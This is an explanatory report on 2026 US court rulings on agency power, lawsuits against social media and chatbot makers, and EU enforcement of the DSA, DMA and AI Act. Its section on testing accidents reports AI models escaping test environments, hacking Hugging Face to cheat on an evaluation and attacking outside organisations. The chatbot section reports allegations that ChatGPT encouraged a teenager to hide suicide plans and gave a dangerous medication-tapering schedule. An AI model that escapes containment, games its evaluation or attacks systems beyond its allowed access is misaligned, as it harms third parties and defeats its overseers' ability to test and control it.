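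In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered AT&T to pay $57 million and Verizon $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the FCC could issue such orders without a jury, because a company can refuse to pay. To collect the money, the Justice Department must then sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury. Until the department wins, the company owes no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid penalty against it. The Congressional Research Service says that more companies may now refuse to pay, and that the Justice Department could decline to sue even when the FCC has found a violation.

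On the same day, the Court unanimously held that the SEC can recover a wrongdoer's profits without proving that investors lost money, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). In 2021, Congress had expressly authorised the SEC to seek such profits, but it has not given the FTC the same authority.

Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* reads the FCC ruling as a sign that the Court wants to limit *Jarkesy*. Its author works for a group that filed a brief on the FCC's side, but the lopsided vote supports his reading. The next test is whether the Labor Department can itself judge cases about temporary foreign farm workers. The Court has scheduled argument for 10 November 2026.

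### Trump v. Slaughter

These decisions limit what an agency can do, and *Trump v. Slaughter* changed who controls it. Since 1914 the FTC's five commissioners had served seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter, who had dissented from the Facebook settlement, and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

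Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In that case, President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a conservative FTC commissioner over policy, and a unanimous Supreme Court held that he needed a legal cause to do so. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a court or legislature and involved no executive power.

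On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. He relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on a 1926 decision about a postmaster. The FTC clearly exercises executive power, he wrote, because it makes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies in court. He argued that independence had only made commissioners more dependent on Congress, and that voters know whom to blame if commissioners answer to the president.

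Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling when it created dozens of agencies. She argued that the other safeguards depend on job protection. A president can get around the limit on party membership by dismissing everyone from the other party, and the FTC had only two commissioners left by the time of the decision. She also warned that presidents could use agencies to punish enemies and reward allies.

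Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this concern. He noted that Congress had given commissions power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them. He wrote that agencies can still judge disputes in-house, "but now the house is white". A business that has offended the president might escape one agency only to face another. Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to take these powers back, since a president would veto the attempt.

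The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the central bank's governors, over allegations, which she denied, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let her stay in office while her case continues. Roberts wrote that the law entitled her to notice of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that she had received neither. He also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the first national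 banks, which early Congresses had kept largely free of presidential control.

The decision does not settle whether Trump can eventually dismiss Cook. It is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*, because the Federal Reserve regulates banks as well as setting interest rates. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the four dissenters, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The exception is unlikely to help an AI agency, which would have no plausible predecessor from the 1790s.

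### Can an AI agency still be independent?

Branch (2026) argues in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the decision will change how the FTC behaves, especially towards AI. Without a comprehensive AI law, commissioners have to decide what counts as unfair or deceptive, and they now do so knowing that the president can dismiss them. Branch's main evidence is a policy statement on AI that the FTC issued days after the ruling. The statement closely follows the White House's programme and claims that federal law may displace some state AI laws. However, the FTC already had a Republican chairman and no Democrats, so it might well have issued the same statement if Slaughter had won.

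In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, MacCarthy (2026) expects little to change. Presidents could already choose a commission's chair, who sets its priorities, and policy has long swung with elections, as in the FCC's repeated reversals on net neutrality. He also cites the FDA, which never had this protection from presidential removal. MacCarthy had proposed an independent commission for digital companies, and he still prefers several members from both parties to a single administrator because he thinks this would leave the agency some autonomy.

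*Slaughter* supports a 2025 order requiring independent commissions to submit important rules to the White House office that reviews regulations. Susan Dudley, who once ran that office, welcomes this support in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*. She thinks the reviews will make the commissions analyse costs and benefits more carefully, though she also worries about sharper swings in policy.

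MacCarthy is right about general policy, but the ruling matters more in cases against particular companies. In 2019 Slaughter and Chopra could tell the public why they thought Facebook had been treated too leniently, and the president could not lawfully dismiss them for it. The monopoly case against Meta began under Trump, continued under President Biden and went to trial under Trump again. When a reporter asked FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson in 2025 about the possibility that Trump would tell him to drop such a case, Ferguson replied that he would obey lawful orders but would be very surprised to receive that instruction. A commissioner who disobeyed would now have no legal protection against dismissal.

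This is a particular problem for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models, and their executives deal directly with the White House. A president could protect a friendly developer or threaten one that criticizes the administration. Voters can punish a president for this only if they find out, and they are unlikely to base their vote on one enforcement case. Existing settlements are vulnerable too. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) warns that changes in leadership may affect consent orders, and Meta's order has 14 years left.

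Congress can still create an expert AI commission, but it probably cannot make one that both enforces the law and is independent of the president. It might be able to protect the independence of a body that only tests models and reports to Congress, because Roberts left room for offices that investigate and inform without enforcing anything. Such a body could report that a model is dangerous, but someone else would have to act on the finding.

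### What Congress can still grant

Most of the other losses come from vague or missing language in statutes, which Congress can fix. An AI law could grant the following powers.

| Power | What Congress would need to write |
|---|---|
| Approval before release | Which models need approval, what evidence the developer must provide, and that it may not release the model without approval |
| Technical rules | Which terms and thresholds the agency may define, and within what limits |
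| Refunds | That a court can order refunds and the surrender of profits when the agency sues |
| Fines | That the government must prove its case to a jury before it collects, or that the company can choose a court instead of the agency |
| Lawsuits | That the agency's own lawyers can sue without the Justice Department |
| Shared control | That the agency needs a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, to act |

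Approval before release should survive *Jarkesy* more easily than fines, because an official who refuses an application is not imposing a penalty. The statute would have to be explicit, as the drug law is. But Congress should not write every technical detail into it, because a threshold that identifies the most capable models in 2027 could be useless by 2029. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can let the agency update the threshold.

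The Congressional Research Service suggests limiting a president's control over an agency by requiring a minimum number of members for a vote, or a larger majority to pass one, but warns that these rules could slow the agency or stop it from acting. Who benefits from a deadlock depends on whether the agency acts before or after a product is released. If it can only punish companies after release, a president could dismiss enough members to leave it unable to vote, and developers would keep selling. If developers need approval first, the same dismissals would delay their products, so they would press the president to fill the seats.

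Requiring approval would also let a president hurt a developer by having officials delay its model for political reasons. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to decide by a fixed date and give written reasons, and by letting the developer go to court if the agency misses the deadline. Congress should not let the model go on sale automatically when the deadline passes, as drugs could under the 1938 Act.

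## Jury verdicts against social media companies and lawsuits over chatbots

Injured people and state attorneys general can sue under existing law without waiting for Congress to strengthen an agency. In 2026 they won the first jury verdict over the design of social media, and Meta agreed to pay most of the states up to $17.1 billion. Lawyers are now bringing similar claims against the makers of chatbots.

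### Kaley against Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian also known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at age 6. She joined Instagram at 9, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), or at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Either way, she was under Instagram's minimum age of 13. She said her compulsive use of both services worsened her depression and anxiety and left her fixated on supposed flaws in her appearance. She sued Meta, YouTube's owner Google, Snap and TikTok. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

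Kaley's lawyers argued that the companies were negligent in designing features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds, and that they failed to warn users of a danger they knew about. The lawyers hoped to avoid Section 230 by making claims that did not depend on what anyone had posted. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl had refused to apply the stricter rules for defective products to social media, so Kaley had to prove both that the designs were dangerous and that the companies had behaved unreasonably.

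Kaley's best evidence came from Meta's own files. One document contained the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Kaley testified that she used to hurry to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

The companies blamed Kaley's problems on her childhood. Her medical records described abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. Google's lawyer also said that YouTube had offered parental controls and limits on notifications for years. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Kaley did not have to show that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one.

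On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google liable. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and Google for 30 percent. It also found that both companies had acted with malice and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, bringing the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), so its share of the verdict equals about 11 minutes of sales.

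The files are strong evidence that Meta wanted to attract children and keep them on its apps, but much weaker evidence that Instagram made this woman ill. Two of the twelve jurors were not persuaded that it did. Three voted against the damages, and California allows no more than three dissenting jurors in a civil verdict. Every other plaintiff has a different medical history, and the lawyers probably chose a good case to try first. Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026), called it "probably an exceptionally strong case".

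In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to The American Bazaar, she reasoned that Section 230 does not cover a company's design choices, and that she had repeatedly told jurors to ignore content. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed within a week. If the appeal judges decide that an endless feed cannot be separated from the posts in it, thousands of other cases could fail too. The American Bazaar reports more than 3,300 in California's state courts and about 2,400 in a federal court there.

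Few of these cases have reached a jury. The first school district chosen for trial, in Kentucky, settled with all four companies in May. In October, Meta settled with two teenagers around the start of the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### Larger sums for the states

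The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe children were on its apps. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning harm to the whole community. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also limited users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month and restricted Meta's AI chatbots, but PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that he set no deadline for the changes.

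A different New Mexico jury decided in September that Meta had misled users about privacy, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The jurors found more than 43 million violations of state law (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The judge set the penalty at $25 billion, five times what the FTC had obtained in 2019 after the same scandal. Meta's lawyers had argued for $3.4 billion at most. An appeals court could well reduce the total.

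States can win far more than Kaley did because consumer-protection laws let them collect a penalty for each violation. The privacy penalty came to about $580 per violation. The state did not have to prove that deception made any particular person ill.

In August, nine days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay them $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. Texas settled separately for over $1 billion. The table compares the main sums with Meta's 2025 revenue.

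| Case | Amount | Equivalent in Meta's sales | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley (Meta's share) | $4.2 million | 11 minutes | Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety | $375 million | 16 hours | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico, public nuisance | $567 million | 25 hours | Meta said it would appeal |
| Multistate settlement, guaranteed part | $12 billion over ten years | 22 days | Settled, subject to court approval |
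| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 45 days | Meta said it would appeal |

The settlement also changes Meta's apps. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026), teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restrictions. Meta must also hide "like" counts from teenagers, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and check ages more carefully. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) reports that most of the duties last ten years and that courts can enforce them.

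An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data, and will report to a committee of attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but can reject the auditor's recommendations. The public will receive summaries, while the full reports will apparently stay confidential. The settlement leaves in place the endless feed, one of the features Kaley's lawyers attacked.

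If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties, or a law imposes them, Meta must tighten its daily limit to one hour and pay the additional $5 billion. Yet Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join, presumably because it fears losing teenagers to apps with looser rules more than it minds the extra payment. A law scholar writing in Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) describes the deal as roughly a 1 percent tax and an attempt to restrict Meta's rivals.

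### The chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker (Character Technologies), its founders, and Google, which had close ties to the company. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a language model's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Garcia could therefore challenge the lack of age checks, for example. The ruling does not bind other judges, and the companies settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed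 terms, so no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. But Character Technologies had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while the lawsuits were pending.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his plans from his family, and that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards and broke its terms of use.

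Many more families have since sued, some over harms unrelated to suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. California's courts now handle many of the cases against OpenAI together, as they did with the social media cases.

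States are also modeling lawsuits against OpenAI on their case against Meta. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If the states win their deception claims, they could collect penalties without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

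### Proving that a model caused an injury

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to stop taking a seizure medicine, follows the schedule it gives, and is badly hurt in a seizure. To win a product liability case, the patient must show that the model was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

A bad answer does not prove a defect, because every model makes mistakes. In many states the patient would need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, such as a filter that refuses to write medication schedules. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an expert could replay the conversation 1,000 times with the filter and 1,000 times without it. If the dangerous schedule appeared 40 times without the filter and 10 times with it, the filter would have prevented about three-quarters of the dangerous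 answers:

(40 − 10) / 40 = 75 percent.

A civil plaintiff generally has to prove that a claim is more likely true than not, so 75 percent would be good evidence that the filter would have stopped the answer this patient received. If the schedule still appeared 30 times with the filter, the figure would be only 25 percent, and the patient would need other evidence. The developer could also argue that the filter would block too many useful answers. The test is reliable only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model that the patient used, with its instructions and settings. Companies replace their models every few months, so a law requiring them to preserve old versions would greatly help plaintiffs.

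The patient must then prove that the answer led to the injury. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have better evidence of this than Kaley did, because the transcript shows what the user asked, what the model replied and often what the user planned to do next, while a teenager's depression can't be traced to a particular hour of scrolling. But the developer can argue that the patient had already decided to stop the medicine, or ignored a doctor's warning. Suicide cases are harder still, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions.

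Physical injury and death clearly count as damage under product liability law. Someone who loses money because of bad tax advice usually has to rely on contract or consumer-protection law instead. A person whom a model has only put at risk generally can't sue at all, so nobody can use product liability to challenge a dangerous model before it hurts someone.

Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. This would settle whether AI systems count as products, a question Kuhl and Conway answered differently for social media and chatbots, but plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers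 publish details of how their models work. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

California has gone further. Since January 2026, a company there can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that break rules, such as those on responding to users who mention suicide.

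### Can lawsuits replace regulation?

Lawsuits are good at uncovering what a company knew. Kaley's lawyers obtained Meta's plans for attracting children. By contrast, the outside assessor under the FTC's 2012 order found Facebook's privacy controls effective while Cambridge Analytica held its users' data. Lawsuits also need no new agency, and a president can dismiss every FTC commissioner but not a jury or a state attorney general. They can also achieve changes that would be hard to legislate. In Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), the law lecturer Leah Plunkett points out that a statute restricting appearance filters might violate free speech or conflict with Section 230, but Meta could agree to restrict them.

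However, a company can pay to settle a case before the most damaging evidence comes out. Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify in Oakland, but the settlement meant he did not have to.

Lawsuits are also slow. Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, told the Harvard Gazette that Facebook introduced its "like" button in 2009 and that researchers were warning about its effects on adolescents by 2013. In 2026, when a child who had joined at 13 in 2013 would have been 26, Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers.

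Lawsuits against tobacco companies took even longer to succeed. The US surgeon general concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but juries tended to blame smokers for their own choices, and for decades the companies paid almost nothing. In the 1990s, states began suing to recover the cost of treating smokers, so they did not have to defend any individual's decision to smoke. In the same decade, leaks and court orders released millions of pages of company documents, which showed that executives had known nicotine was addictive while they denied it in public.

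In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters. They raised cigarette prices to cover the cost. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to about 20 percent in 2009, although taxes and anti-smoking advertising campaigns also contributed. States spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking. They also passed laws requiring new companies to set aside money for future claims, so that these companies could not undercut those that had settled. The arrangement gave states a financial interest in the established companies' sales, much as the Meta settlement gives them an interest in binding Meta's rivals.

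The 1998 settlement restricted marketing but placed few limits on the cigarettes themselves. The FDA had tried to regulate tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. Congress gave it that power in 2009. The FDA can now set standards for what cigarettes contain, and most new tobacco products need its approval before sale. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the law, while its competitors complained that advertising limits would protect its lead.

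The history of tobacco suggests that lawsuits can help bring about regulation by exposing what companies knew and making them readier to accept rules, but it offers little evidence that lawsuits are enough on their own. Sandvig worries that the Meta settlement could delay legislation because people may think the problem is solved. The delay could matter more with AI, since a developer may release several new models before a court has ruled on the first.

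Liability is weakest against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Further safety work would cost $1 billion and halve the risk. The work is worth doing, because it would reduce the expected damage by 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the work would reduce its own expected loss by only 1 percent of that, or $500 million, and a developer that considered only its liability would skip it.

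The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. Developers would then pay before a catastrophe left them unable to. However, a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For Kaley's $3 million, that would allow less than $30 million. Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, which would add the insurer's money to the developer's. An insurer might require safety tests before covering a model, but it would have no past catastrophes on which to base its price.

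## The European Union's laws for platforms and AI

The European Union has set specific duties for the largest technology companies in advance, whereas lawsuits over social media and chatbots usually start after somebody says a product hurt them, and the plaintiff has to show that the company broke a fairly general law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is in charge of enforcing these duties. The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), both from 2022, cover online platforms, and the AI Act followed in 2024. All three apply directly in the 27 member states, including to companies based outside the EU.

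### Extra duties for the largest platforms

European law never protected platforms as broadly as Section 230 does. Under rules adopted in 2000, a service that stores users' posts generally loses its protection if it learns that a post is illegal and leaves it up, which is close to the rule Kenneth Zeran wanted in his case against AOL. The Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps the 2000 rule and adds duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of its population.

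The Commission decides which services are large enough. Its list includes Facebook, TikTok, AliExpress and the German fashion retailer Zalando, and nearly half the companies on it are not American (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

A listed company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including its recommendation algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. The company must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit every year. It chooses its own auditor, as Facebook did under the FTC's 2012 order, but the DSA bars fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company. Outsiders can also check the auditor's work, because approved researchers can demand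 data and the Commission can make a company explain its algorithms.

The DMA limits the market power of "gatekeepers", companies with at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of at least €75 billion. A gatekeeper must also run a service, such as an app store or search engine, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It may not rank its own products above those of competitors, and it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company has a monopoly, which the FTC failed to do in its case against Meta.

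Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The DMA's limit is 10 percent, or 20 percent for a repeated breach. These limits rise with a company's turnover, unlike the fixed limit that kept Britain's fine on Facebook so small.

### Five fines and their effects

The main fines of 2025 and 2026 were far below these limits.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Main breach |
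|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | Stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | Made users pay or let it combine their data for advertising |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | Sold misleading "verified" badges and obstructed researchers |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550 million | Did too little to stop sales of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods |
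| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million | Favoured its own search results and restricted app developers |

The AliExpress fine was the largest so far under the DSA, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026). Google's fine was the company's first under the DMA, according to *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fine was about $1 billion, or roughly 22 hours of sales for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. The DMA would have allowed a fine of about 36 days' sales.

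The orders that accompany the fines can matter more than the fines themselves. After its fine, Apple let developers link to outside offers, though it introduced new fees. Meta agreed to give Europeans a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026. In 2024, TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, about 100 days after the Commission opened an investigation. But most cases take much longer. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023, took two years to reach its first decision and left other parts of the case open.

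Apple, Meta and X all challenged their fines in court. Other companies have contested the Commission's decision to list them as very large platforms. Zalando and Amazon lost in the EU's General Court and appealed to the Court of Justice. The pornography site Stripchat lost in October 2026. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a company's duties. Amazon was temporarily allowed to delay publishing information about its advertisers, but Peers notes that a higher court overturned that decision.

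The Commission is also examining many of the features that Kaley's lawyers attacked in Los Angeles. In July 2026 it found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook violated the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The Commission has an easier task than Kaley did, because Meta can break the DSA by failing to assess or reduce a risk, even if nobody can prove which users became ill. In a separate case, the Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

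### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Every provider must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

A provider has more duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. It must also secure the model against theft and try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model.

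These duties are broad, and a company could easily dispute what counts as adequate testing. In July 2025 the Commission therefore published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write down in advance which risks they will accept, to let outside evaluators test their models in most cases, and to send the Commission a safety report when they release a model. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

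Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the legal duties behind it either way. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the law, so it must show that it complies with the law in some other way.

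The AI Act doesn't require approval before sale. A developer can release a model once it decides it has met its duties, and the Commission has to find any mistakes afterwards. This is much weaker than the American rule for drugs, though the developer must still do the tests and keep the evidence.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began. Some companies seem to have done little in the first year. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that their summaries of training material were still vague.

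The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and interview staff. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If a model is too risky, the Commission can order the provider to make it safer, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A company also risks a fine if it sends misleading information or refuses access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Before August 2026, access was voluntary. Anthropic, for example, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe.

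The maximum fine for these providers is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of $50 billion, that is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

This equals 11 days of the company's sales. As a share of revenue, it is a third of what Facebook paid the FTC in 2019. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

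Suppose a fifth of the provider's sales, or $10 billion a year, come from Europe and depend on one model. If the Commission made the company withdraw the model, the lost revenue would equal the maximum fine after 55 days. A withdrawal that lasts for months is therefore a stronger threat than the fine. It would also deprive European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission will probably be reluctant to order one.

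So far, the European Commission has relied mostly on discussion. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes private "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. These talks can fix a problem faster than a formal case, but outsiders can't tell whether officials are pressing a company hard or accepting its excuses.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

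### Do the rules cover an accident during testing?

Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models did this to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

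The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission was still assessing their answers in early December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January 2027, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

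The companies could plausibly defend themselves by pointing out that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that both incidents happened during tests. But Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* shows that providers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that come from "the development" of those models. The Commission could argue that letting a model escape from a test shows a failure to assess those risks. This argument would be stronger for a model already on sale, because the exemption covers work before release. If the Commission loses, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments before release without answering to the AI Office for them.

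The incidents also showed how much the EU depends on companies to report their own mistakes. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might help it learn of the next incident sooner.

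The AI Office's staff numbers limit what it can investigate. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety. Those two teams have about two people for each company that received questions in August. The FDA's drug centre had thousands of staff even after the cuts of 2025. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. That seems right, since a team this small can't examine every provider closely.

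### The Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed another part of the AI Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. This part covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
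|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

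The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a DSA investigation in January after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The Omnibus did not delay the duties of general-purpose model providers.

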